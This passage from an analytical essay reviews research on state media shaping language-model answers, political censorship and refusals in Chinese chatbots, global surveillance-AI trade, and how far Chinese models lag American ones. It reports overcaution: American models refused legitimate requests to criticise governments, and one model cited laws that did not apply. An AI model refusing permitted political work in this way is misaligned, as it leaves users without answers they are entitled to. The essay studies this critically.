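The 80 percent is the share of comparisons in which the copy's answer was friendlier, with 50 percent meaning no difference. It isn't the share of answers that were propaganda or a measure of how much friendlier they were. With 144 questions, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way. More importantly, that copy's additional training consisted entirely of scripted news, which makes up only a small part of the Chinese text in CulturaX. A commercial model is trained on the scripted articles along with much other text, so the experiment shows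 that such articles can change a model's answers but not how much they have changed ChatGPT's. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how closely their training resembles the companies'.

The fourth study therefore compared commercial models' answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants judged unlabelled pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated into the same language. They judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese friendlier to China's government 75 percent of the time, but only about half the time when the questions were not about China. When a language model judged the answers, each company's larger model showed a larger gap. The share was 69 percent for Claude Sonnet and 88 percent for Claude Opus, and 73 percent for GPT-3.5 and 84 percent for GPT-4o. The fifth study found the same tendency with questions real users had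 asked about Xi or the party.

This gap could have causes other than state media. Chinese speakers may think better of their government than English speakers do, and a model could adapt its answer to where a user seems to live. The Llama experiment is some evidence against a purely cultural explanation, because scripted news had a larger effect than other Chinese text.

Waight and colleagues' last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of a language. The researchers asked models about each country's politics in that language and in English. Where the press was less free, models answered more favourably in the local language than in English. The result doesn't depend on China, which was not among the 37. The pattern also held when the researchers used Chinese or Spanish in place of English. This is evidence against the possibility that the gap arises only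 because English-language media are unusually critical of dictators, without any influence from local propaganda. The result is still a correlation, and countries with little press freedom also differ from the others in wealth and in how much text they put online.

The published studies tested old models. *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs*, the researchers' summary in Good Authority, reports an audit of the newer GPT-5.5 in 38 countries, which again found that state media control affected the model's answers. The project's companion site also reports repeats of the memorisation test and the comparison between Chinese and English on newer models (Waight and colleagues).

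Waight and colleagues think this influence has been unintentional so far. But state media articles are usually free to read, while many commercial publishers are making theirs harder to collect. Governments could also start writing for the models on purpose. Roberts told Truex that Russia had tried this by putting up large numbers of websites for web crawlers to pick up. Democracies could do it too. Waight and colleagues found signs of a similar influence from public health agencies' vaccine schedules, so the influence probably depends on how much consistent text an institution publishes and how little else exists in the language. Autocracies have an advantage because they can also silence anyone who contradicts them.

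### The same question in two scripts

Differences in translation can affect comparisons between Chinese and English. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, avoided this problem by asking questions with the same wording and grammar in Simplified characters, which mainland China uses, and in Traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong. A model processes the two sets of characters as different symbols and may associate them with different sources.

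When asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified Chinese characters, ChatGPT described their food, music and festivals and mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority. When asked in Traditional characters, it described surveillance, concentration camps and genocide.

The team, two of whom work with the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, built CensorshipDetector to measure such differences on a larger scale. The classifier judges whether a text looks more like censored or uncensored Chinese writing. They trained it on articles from Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia, and it was 91 percent accurate on news articles outside its training data. The news test matters because the two encyclopedias also differ in style and subject matter, and a classifier could have learned to tell them apart by those differences alone.

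Ahmed and colleagues tested seven models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Answers in Simplified characters tended to be more neutral, less opinionated and closer to censored text. Every model showed a statistically significant difference on at least one measure. With four independent tests at the 5 percent level, a model with no bias would show such a difference about 19 percent of the time, but it is very unlikely that all seven would do so by chance.

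We can't conclude from these results which script gives more accurate answers in general. Traditional Chinese is not a neutral baseline, because writers in Taiwan have their own reasons to criticise Beijing. Material shaped by Chinese information controls probably enters the models through web data used in training. Ahmed and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that many developers use, for 326 websites that follow these controls, including government sites and state media, and found material from 325 of them.

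American models also refuse some political requests, though perhaps for other reasons. Meta's independent Oversight Board asked ten models, nearly all American, to criticise governments. On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 percent of those about five freer countries (Osmonbekov 2026, *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, reporting for Fortune). Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi but produced all five criticising Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests.

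The researchers ran these tests from Australia, where Thai and Cambodian laws against insulting the king don't apply, but Gemini 3 Pro cited such laws in nearly all its refusals about those countries. The refusals look more like the result of applying a known law to the wrong person than of missing data. The Oversight Board's *An Export We Don't Want* says that the cause is unknown and that many of the effects could come from careless testing by companies. The difference between models suggests that developers can avoid the problem.

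### What Chinese models refuse

Chinese developers also have to satisfy their own government, which requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions covered events censored on social media, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and cases from Human Rights Watch reports. They asked most of the models each question in 100 separate conversations.

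| Model | Origin | Year tested | Refusals in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China | 2025 | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 2023 | 10% |
| Llama2-uncensored | United States | 2023 | 2.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | United States | 2023 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | United States | 2025 | 0% |

Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals. DeepSeek gave completely inaccurate answers about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. DeepSeek's refusals and inaccurate answers left users without useful information in 50 to 58 percent of cases, depending on whether the 22 percent covers only the questions it answered or all questions.

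Pan and Xu examined whether the refusals came from training data or from later adjustment by the companies. If censored Chinese text were the main cause, a model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. All the models refused more in Chinese, but the difference between the two languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. On 30 less sensitive questions, such as ones about historical events that China allows people to discuss, the gap between Chinese and foreign models mostly disappeared. This suggests that the gap wasn't due to generally weaker technology, which would have caused problems on those questions too.

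This is good evidence that companies deliberately restrict their models. The refusals also point to later adjustment, because a model that has never read about an event is more likely to invent an answer than to apologise and decline. The nonsense about Liu, however, could come from missing data. This distinction is imperfect because Pan and Xu counted short replies containing phrases such as "I do not know" as refusals, and some of those may have reflected real gaps in the model's knowledge.

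The evidence that the government's rules caused the restrictions is weaker. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model in the study from before the rules took effect in August 2023. But it also came from a university, which might explain its openness just as well. In the interview with Truex, Pan describes a very clear change after the policy came out, but according to the article, the study does not establish a causal link.

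The article also understates the censorship that ordinary users experience, because Pan and Xu sent their questions directly to the models, which bypassed some of the controls in the companies' apps. In manual tests, they saw services end and delete whole conversations. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) studied this blocking in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* and found that companies place filters outside the model because training alone does not make it comply reliably enough.

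### Whether political control makes models less capable

A filter outside the model doesn't change the model's abilities, so it can block an answer about Tiananmen Square without making the model worse at algebra. Training a model to refuse certain questions could weaken those abilities, and removing text from the training data could weaken them further. But most of what a model needs for mathematics, programming or chemistry isn't politically sensitive.

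The performance of Chinese models fits this. Pan and Xu describe DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, as matching the most advanced American models at a fraction of the cost, and Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier since. In their conversation with Truex, Pan and Roberts say Chinese models perform very well on subjects unrelated to politics. So the strongest version of the argument, that a country with heavy censorship can't build a competitive general-purpose model, is wrong.

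Good results do not show that censorship does a model no harm, however. Measuring the harm would require comparing a Chinese model with the same model trained without political restrictions, and none of these studies does that. The usual benchmarks would also miss much of the harm because they mostly test subjects that censors ignore. Chinese developers can also train on English text from countries with a free press. If a country could use only its own censored text, the harm might be much greater.

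Political restrictions sometimes interfere with ordinary tasks. Pan asked DeepSeek for ticket prices and opening times at the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and it deleted the whole conversation when Mao Zedong came up, possibly because of a nearby inscription praising him. Roberts found that DeepSeek refused to analyse some Chinese legal documents and got others wrong. Nobody knows how common such failures are. They matter more when a model is part of a larger program, where a missing answer may go unnoticed. Companies outside China that build on open-weight Chinese models can inherit these failures.

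Compliance also takes up engineers' time. Chinese regulators audit models' answers to political questions. During a 2025 campaign, they reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their filters. This work could delay a release without lowering any test score.

The distinction between general ability and sensitive subjects is less reassuring for a ruler than for a software company. A police analyst or provincial official who asks a model to summarise public complaints is asking about the subjects on which Chinese models refuse, leave things out or make things up. The government could give its officials an unrestricted version, since the security assessments that Pan and Xu describe apply to services for the public. That would remove the refusals, but the model would still have learned about Chinese public opinion from what people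 dared to write.

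## Cross-country data on buying and exporting surveillance AI

Comparing countries can, in principle, show whether democracies buy the same surveillance systems as autocracies. But democracies also tend to be richer, deal with different suppliers and have a freer press, and each of these differences affects either what governments buy or what researchers find out about it.

### Feldstein's index

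Feldstein (2019), in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, found evidence of AI surveillance in 75 of 176 countries. The share of countries with such evidence was 51 percent among liberal democracies, 41 percent among both electoral democracies and electoral autocracies, and 37 percent among closed autocracies. On these figures, regime type is a poor predictor of whether a country has the technology.

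One full-time researcher and some volunteers searched news reports, company websites and other public sources, mostly from 2017 to 2019. They looked for face recognition, "smart policing" software and smart-city platforms, which bring feeds from cameras and other sensors into a control room. Each country then received a yes or a no. A single gift could be enough for a yes, putting a country on the same list as China. In 2017, for example, Huawei gave the French town of Valenciennes a showcase system of cameras with a command centre.

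The gap between liberal democracies and closed autocracies is also uncertain. The four regime classes average 44 countries each, so a 14-point difference has a standard error of about 10 points. Journalists and auditors expose more in open societies, and Feldstein acknowledges that many governments hide their systems. If the researchers found every liberal democracy that uses surveillance AI but missed about a quarter of the closed autocracies that do, the true shares would be equal. They left out Azerbaijan, Belarus and Turkmenistan, among others, because they had only anecdotal evidence for those countries.

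The index does not measure abuse. Feldstein did not try to separate lawful from unlawful surveillance, because too much about it is secret. He thinks autocratic and semi-autocratic governments are more prone to abuse the technology, and that the quality of governance matters most, meaning a country's human rights record, rule of law and independent institutions. Democracy indices largely measure these same things. People who cite Feldstein to show that regime type is irrelevant therefore leave out this part of his argument, though it is his judgement and not a result of the index. He also gives examples of democracies using the technology against protesters, such as police in Baltimore who used face recognition to monitor and arrest them.

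Military spending predicts adoption much better than regime type does. Of the 50 countries that spend most on their armed forces, 40 (80 percent) use AI surveillance, compared with 35 of the other 126 (28 percent). But Feldstein ranked countries by total spending, which depends heavily on the size of the economy. A big country has more cities and police forces, so it is more likely that at least one of them has bought AI surveillance.

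### Who buys from China

A common claim is that autocracies buy their AI from China and democracies buy theirs from the United States. Unver and Ertan (2022), in *Politics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, tested it with data from the Carnegie Endowment, Stanford University and the World Bank. They used a multinomial logit, a model for outcomes that fall into several categories. In its general form,

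$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_0} = a_k + b_k r + c_k z$$

where $P_k$ is the chance of outcome $k$, for example buying from China, and $P_0$ is the chance of a baseline outcome, such as buying from neither country. Regime type is $r$, and $z$ stands for other characteristics, such as income. If regime type has no bearing on whether a country buys from China, $b_k$ for that outcome should be close to zero.

Unver and Ertan found that China and the United States both sell surveillance AI to democracies and autocracies. Regime type affected American exports, which went to a smaller group of wealthy countries, but did not drive Chinese exports. GDP per head and military spending were among the strongest predictors of buying American AI, but the study found no robust pattern for Chinese AI.

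*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), written by the same four economists as *AI-tocracy*, reached a different conclusion about China. The economists started from the 1,300 sources in Feldstein's bibliography, of which 313 described an export deal. They then searched company websites and the news for deals by the firms he had named and by 2,878 surveillance AI companies in a financial database. Software extracted the buyer, seller and year, and research assistants checked the results. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with buyers in 136 countries. By this measure, nearly every sizeable country has imported some surveillance AI, so a yes-or-no index like Feldstein's would barely distinguish between them.

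China made 250 of the deals and the United States 215. Among the 100 largest economies, China sold to 83 countries and the United States to 57. These figures are hard to reconcile with Unver and Ertan's finding that more countries import surveillance and policing AI from the United States than from China. Feldstein also found Chinese technology in 63 countries and American technology in 32, so most of the evidence is against Unver and Ertan's finding.

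Beraja and colleagues divide countries by their score on Polity, an index that runs from −10 to 10. Those that score 7 or more are mature democracies, and the rest are autocracies and weak democracies. The table gives the average number of deals per country among the 100 largest economies.

| Seller | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
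| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies import more than twice as much surveillance AI in total as autocracies and weak democracies, which agrees with Feldstein. The latter buy slightly more from China, but the difference of 0.6 deals has a standard error of about 0.5.

The gap becomes clearer when the economists compare countries with economies of similar size at similar distances from the seller. The next table shows, in percentage points, how much more likely autocracies and weak democracies are than mature democracies to have bought any surveillance AI from each seller, minus the same gap for other advanced technologies. That second gap is close to zero for both sellers, so subtracting it barely changes the figures. Standard errors are in brackets.

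| Deals included | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| All years | +22 (10) | −2 (8) |
| All years, allowing for foreign aid from the seller | +22 (11) | +1 (8) |
| Up to 2017 | +17 (10) | −23 (10) |

China probably does lean towards less democratic buyers, though how much is very uncertain. The bottom row also helps reconcile the two studies on the United States. Before 2018, American companies were much less likely to sell to autocracies and weak democracies, as Unver and Ertan would expect. The gap closed afterwards, even though Microsoft, IBM and Google adopted policies restricting such sales from 2018 onwards. Only those three of the 23 American companies in the data did so.

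For an average pair of countries, an autocracy or weak democracy is 0.5 percentage points less likely than a mature democracy to import surveillance AI, and 3.8 points less likely to import another advanced technology, such as drones or robots. Beraja and colleagues take the difference as a sign of special demand for surveillance. Their claim that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI in general is true only relative to these countries' imports of the other technologies.

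Autocracies' shortfall in surveillance AI may also look small because few pairs of countries trade it at all. The 1,636 deals involve at most 8 percent of the more than 20,000 pairs, whereas about 40 percent of pairs trade in a typical other technology. The shortfall of 3.8 points in other technologies is about a tenth of 40, and the shortfall of 0.5 points in surveillance AI is a sixteenth of 8. The second fraction is larger if fewer than 8 percent of pairs have a deal, which is likely because many pairs signed several. Autocracies could therefore lag proportionally as far behind in surveillance AI as in other technologies. The finding about China does not have this problem, because China sells surveillance AI to so many countries.

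### Other explanations for the pattern

Income is the most obvious alternative explanation. The trade study controls for the size of a country's economy but not, in its main estimates, for income per head. Bangladesh and Denmark had economies of similar size in 2021, yet a Danish city can afford suppliers that a Bangladeshi city cannot. If Chinese systems are cheaper, poor countries will favour them, and many poor countries are not mature democracies. The median Chinese deal was worth $22.5 million and the median deal from elsewhere $21.5 million, but the study has values for only about 5 percent of deals and no data on how many cameras the money bought.

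They did compare regime type with 167 other characteristics of the buyers, and few were associated with a larger increase in imports from China. However, they substituted these characteristics for regime type one at a time. To separate the two explanations, they would have to include both income per head and regime type in the same model.

It is harder to decide whether to control for military spending. A rich state with hostile neighbours may buy both tanks and surveillance cameras whatever its regime type, in which case researchers should control for military spending. But a ruler may also spend heavily on the military because he cannot rely on winning elections. Controlling for that spending would then remove part of the effect of regime type, so estimates with and without the control measure different things.

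A country's existing ties with suppliers could matter too. Feldstein reports that Chinese sales pitches often come with soft loans, and that Kenya, Laos, Mongolia, Uganda and Uzbekistan might not otherwise have had access to the equipment. AI surveillance was about as common among members of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, as among all countries. Of the 86 members, 36 (42 percent) had the technology, compared with 43 percent of all countries, although Feldstein sees considerable overlap between membership and AI surveillance.

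In the trade data, countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI, and controlling for aid barely changed the gap between regime types. But countries can have other ties to China. A government whose telephone network already runs on Huawei equipment, for example, may find it easiest to order Huawei cameras too. Countries with little domestic investment in AI also imported more from China, perhaps because they had no local company to buy from. The data leave out purchases from domestic firms, so they miss much of what the United States, Israel and China deploy.

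Finally, the data on deals come mostly from press releases and news reports, and American companies may keep quiet about selling to dictators while Huawei advertises its sales. Beraja and colleagues repeated their comparisons between China and other exporters without the United States and got very similar results. That check does not rule out the problem if European and Israeli companies are equally discreet. Companies do announce some awkward sales, such as an American firm's deal with Kuwait, which is somewhat reassuring.

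### Purchases in years of unrest

Chinese police buy more face recognition after local protests, and foreign governments might do the same. Beraja and colleagues tested this by comparing each country with itself over time, again measuring unrest with the GDELT news database. In a year with one standard deviation more unrest, an autocracy or weak democracy was 7 percentage points more likely to sign a deal with a Chinese company (standard error 4 points). Allowing each country its own trend over time raises the estimate to 9 points (standard error 5 points).

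The effect appears only in the year of the unrest, and imports were no higher than usual one or two years later. In the abstract of the 2025 version, Beraja and colleagues describe these imports as "following" unrest, but their wording in the abstract of an earlier version, "in years of domestic unrest", was more accurate. Annual data can't show whether a government signed a contract before or after protests in the same year. A city-wide camera system also takes time to negotiate, so some of the deals signed in a year of unrest must have been under discussion before it began. Imports didn't rise in the years before unrest, which makes it less likely that governments were stocking up in advance.

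The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) repeats the claim that autocracies and weak democracies import more surveillance technology, "especially following" periods of unrest. Its wording is so close to the trade study's that the report should probably not count as separate evidence.

News coverage could produce the same pattern without any response from governments. In years when foreign journalists pay more attention to a country, GDELT records more unrest there and the press reports more contracts. The unrest measure is broad enough for this to matter, since it includes investigations, sanctions and expressions of disapproval as well as protests. But if coverage were the whole explanation, deals with American companies and deals between China and mature democracies should also rise in years of unrest, and neither does. American sales to autocracies and weak democracies are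 so few that a modest rise might escape notice, but mature democracies buy nearly as much from China as autocracies and weak democracies do, so a rise there would be easier to detect.

Chinese arms sales to these countries follow a similar pattern, but Chinese investment in their infrastructure does not. Governments under pressure therefore seem to be buying tools of coercion in general, including AI.

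### What happens to the buyers' institutions

Beraja and colleagues then looked at elections in 46 autocracies and weak democracies. Their election index covers factors such as harassment of the opposition, media bias and violence at the polls. Between 2005–2007 and about 2020, the index fell by 0.56 more in countries whose imports of Chinese surveillance AI during periods of high unrest were one standard deviation higher. This is a large decline, as the standard deviation of scores in this group of countries is 0.6. The relationship held after controlling for total unrest, trade and GDP. Mature democracies that bought the same technology showed no clear decline.

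The economists think the imports and the damage to elections may both result from a government's decision to tighten control, so they do not conclude that the imports caused the damage. Imports from the United States support this reading because they were also associated with a decline, of 0.67, although that estimate is less precise. If Chinese technology were itself the cause, through its design or the advice that came with it, American technology should do less harm.

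They also found that only 1 of 21 heavy importers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 light importers. If imports made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 11 percent of the time.

### Ready-made systems in hybrid regimes

Carrozza and colleagues suspect that AI helps hybrid regimes most because they can buy cameras, software and a control room as a package, without first building a network of local officials and informants like China's. Once a government has linked the cameras to the national identity database, the system is hard to remove, and the next government, democratic or not, inherits it.

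Feldstein's index does not directly support the claim that hybrid regimes have the strongest demand. If they did, adoption should peak in the middle of the scale, but it was flat across the two middle classes and highest among liberal democracies. Carrozza and colleagues could still be right, because their claim is about what governments gain from the technology, and a hybrid regime could buy less than France and gain more political control from it.

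The trade study is more relevant, but it puts hybrid regimes and closed autocracies in one group. The decline it measures in election scores must come from countries that still hold elections, because those that hold none already receive the lowest possible score. That fits the argument about hybrid regimes, but it is partly a product of the index, which cannot register a closed autocracy becoming more repressive.

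A direct test would estimate

$$\Delta Q_j = a + b\,I_j + c\,H_j + d\,I_j H_j + e_j$$

where $\Delta Q_j$ is the change in the quality of country $j$'s elections, $I_j$ is its imports of surveillance AI during unrest and $H_j$ is 1 for a hybrid regime and 0 for a closed autocracy. If imports go with more damage in hybrid regimes, $d$ will be negative. The existing data are too sparse for this. If the 46 countries split evenly, the standard error of $d$ would be roughly twice that of the overall estimate, or about 0.4. The test could then reliably detect only a difference of more than 0.8, which is larger than the whole effect that Beraja and colleagues found. A better measure of repression than election quality would also be necessary, for the reason just given.

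In Africa, governments with far smaller administrations than China's are buying such packages. Bencherif, in *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship*, cites a March 2026 study by the Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network that found 11 governments had spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance, including over $470 million by Nigeria. Chinese companies and banks supplied or financed much of the equipment, and Israeli firms provided most of the rest. In 2019, Feldstein found AI surveillance in less than a quarter of sub-Saharan countries and expected the number to rise.

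The researchers found little evidence that the cameras reduced crime. According to Bencherif, the cameras were concentrated where opposition parties organise and where protests had taken place, not where ordinary crime was highest. Their placement does not show that they worked. It is better evidence of political purpose than any count of deals, though opposition parties and protests also tend to be in city centres, where any government would put cameras first.

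The argument about hybrid regimes is weakest on whether an imported package can replace a network of people. Guo's findings on neighbourhood agents in China suggest that cameras cannot do everything these agents do. Police can use an imported control room to see a crowd forming, but without such agents nobody will have visited the organisers the week before. For AI in general, the World Bank also considers importing tools insufficient, because AI works best where electricity, internet access, skills and institutions are strong and data are available in local languages. Developing countries are often short of all of these.

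On the other hand, a hybrid regime may not need a system as thorough as China's. Its ruler has to win an unfair election and keep a few hundred opposition organisers in check. Face recognition that works in the capital could be enough for that. To find out, researchers would need to compare buyer governments that have many local agents and informants with those that have few, but none of the cross-country datasets includes a count of them.

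## Which states build frontier models

In late 2026, only American and Chinese companies build frontier models, though many governments buy surveillance AI. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, but the United States and China largely control the infrastructure behind it, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026). There are therefore two main cases for studying whether autocracy helps or hinders the building of frontier AI.

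### The leading laboratories

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest American models, and Amazon, Meta and xAI also train large ones. The main Chinese developers are Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Xiaomi and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). The ranking depends on the index, and the table combines October scores from two. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports scores from the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one scale.

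| Model | Developer | Country | Intelligence Index | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | United States | 58 | 169 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | China | 55 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | United States | 53 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | United States | 53 | 166 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | United States | 53 | 166 |

On the first index, Moonshot beat OpenAI and Google. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, notes that it also overtook models from Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Meta. But a two-point lead on one index is weak evidence that a model is more capable. The same index rates GPT-6 Astra level with Claude Fable 5.1, while Epoch AI estimates a 99 percent chance that Astra is more capable. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set an ECI record of 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe both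 results in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*.

Elsewhere, the best-known developer of large general-purpose models is Mistral, in Paris. The United Arab Emirates has paid for its own model family, Falcon, but neither Falcon nor Mistral's models are at the frontier.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

Most published estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than China with the United States. This is a reasonable substitute at present, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. It would not have been in 2023, when Meta, an American company, released Llama 2, which the research firm SemiAnalysis describes as the first open model to approach the frontier.

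Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time. Let $S(t)$ be the best open-weight score on date $t$ and $F(u)$ the best score that any publicly available closed model had reached by date $u$. The lag is then

$$L(t) = t - \min\{u : F(u) \ge S(t)\}$$

On 3 December China's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323 points and was 177 days behind the frontier. China therefore leads the United States by about three months among models that anyone can download.

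The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. It was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. Moonshot itself trailed by 52 days, because it had been selling access to the model since 23 October.

Epoch AI found a wider gap in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses a version of the ECI restricted to that field. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Counting from those releases to mid-October gives a gap of six to seven months. Some of the scores come from only a few tests, and Lee and Barry published before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.

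| Source | Date | What it measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General capability | 3 months |

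The other Epoch AI figures come from its page *Open-weight models*. The British and American governments have also tested how well Chinese models can hack. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks when it was released, but that it was significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

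These estimates could be too low. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. When Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks. Raschka points out that laboratories in both countries may have reached a given score earlier with models they kept private. Some Chinese companies, including Alibaba, keep strong models closed, so an open-weight ranking can miss the best Chinese model.

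A lag in months also does not show how far apart the models are in capability. In May, Epoch AI equated four months with 8 ECI points. If frontier progress were twice as fast, the same four months would equal a gap of 16 points.

### Whether autocracy stifles invention

The argument that autocracy hinders frontier AI development starts from the fears that *AI-tocracy* acknowledges, which discourage founders and drive talented people abroad. Researchers who worry about politics may also avoid risky ideas. Censorship is another handicap, though it seems to do little harm to a model's mathematics or programming. The opposing argument is that an autocratic state is a large and reliable customer, holds data that nobody else has, and can fund an industry for years without asking voters. For example, Chinese face-recognition firms produced more software after they received police contracts.

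*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025), a history for the Carnegie Endowment, offers evidence on several of these mechanisms. The nearest thing to expropriation was the crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to 2022. The authorities stopped the payments company Ant Group's share offering at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed in New York. State entities also took board seats at some companies. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 then showed that China had fallen behind.

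The timing is weak evidence that the crackdown caused the lag, because no other country had an equivalent of ChatGPT either, including democracies that had left their technology companies alone. Democracies also impose large antitrust fines (the European Union has fined Google more), although halting a share offering at the last minute seems less likely in a country with strong courts. The crackdown did not deter everyone. Alibaba, one of its main targets, went on to build the Qwen models, and the founders of DeepSeek and Moonshot started their companies in 2023, but nobody can count the companies that other people decided not to start.

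Fear became more visible after DeepSeek's success in early 2025. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that officials in Zhejiang province screened investors before they could meet the company's leaders and told headhunters to stop approaching its staff. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports. The government also told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. These measures keep talent and secrets in the country for now, but they also give Chinese researchers abroad a good reason not to return. Any resulting harm to Chinese AI would take years to appear in benchmark results.

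Chinese state finance was important early on. Between 2013 and 2018, Chinese governments set up an average of 238 venture capital funds a year, many of them inland, where private investors were scarce. China's share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, ahead of the United States at 38 percent, though much of the money in China's share was private and some was foreign. But this state spending is only loosely linked to today's frontier models. The boom years mostly produced face and speech recognition. DeepSeek came out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in the year to early 2025.

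In China, state demand has more visibly helped spread the models than create them. Local governments and state-owned enterprises rushed to adopt DeepSeek after it had reached the frontier, partly because provincial officials wanted to look competent. The same bodies had hurried to buy AI after the 2017 national AI plan.

The argument from data, which matters most to Harari, has the least support, because the Chinese state's unusual holdings are camera images and police files, not the text that language models need. The state also does not necessarily share its data with AI laboratories. Singer and Sheehan expect China's planned digital identity system to give companies less information about their users and the government more.

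Censorship has helped Chinese developers in one way, by keeping most large Western competitors out of their home market of more than a billion people. The Chinese companies still compete hard with each other, although protection often makes companies lazy.

Private companies build frontier models in both China and the United States, so the two countries' firms look less different than the usual contrast between private America and state-led China implies. The difference is how easily the government can intervene. Singer and Sheehan argue that Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels behind, as in 2023, when regulators softened draft rules for generative AI after companies and scholars objected. If they are right, political control harms innovation most after a success. However, their theory rests on three or four turning points, and the economy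 and technological confidence rose and fell together until 2025, so either could have driven the policy.

### Why two countries cannot settle it

Suppose that Chinese models are three months behind. Regime type is only one of several differences that could explain the lag:

$$\text{lag} = r + c + k + h + m$$

Here $r$ is the effect of regime type, and the other terms are the effects of chips, capital, talent and market size. The data give only one number, the lag, for these five unknowns. The same three-month lag could arise if autocracy slowed China by three months and the other effects cancelled out, or if autocracy sped China up by two months and a shortage of chips slowed it by five.

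Chips are the largest known difference. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The American share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China has about 18 percent of the chips but only 10 percent of the computing power, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that China had three of the roughly 60 very large AI data centres that were running or under construction in July.

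American export controls, which have restricted the sale of advanced chips to China since October 2022, explain part of this. Singer and Sheehan think the controls had only a modest effect at first, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. By mid-2025 a shortage of high-end chips may have been delaying DeepSeek's next model. Some chips may also reach China despite the controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz considers smuggling a possible explanation in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Epoch AI's estimates of computing power rely on customs records, so they could assign smuggled chips to the wrong country.

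A rough calculation suggests that Chinese developers do well with what they have. New computing capacity worldwide doubles about every nine months. If both countries' shares stay constant, China has the computing power that the United States had

$$9 \times \log_2\frac{72}{10} \approx 26 \text{ months}$$

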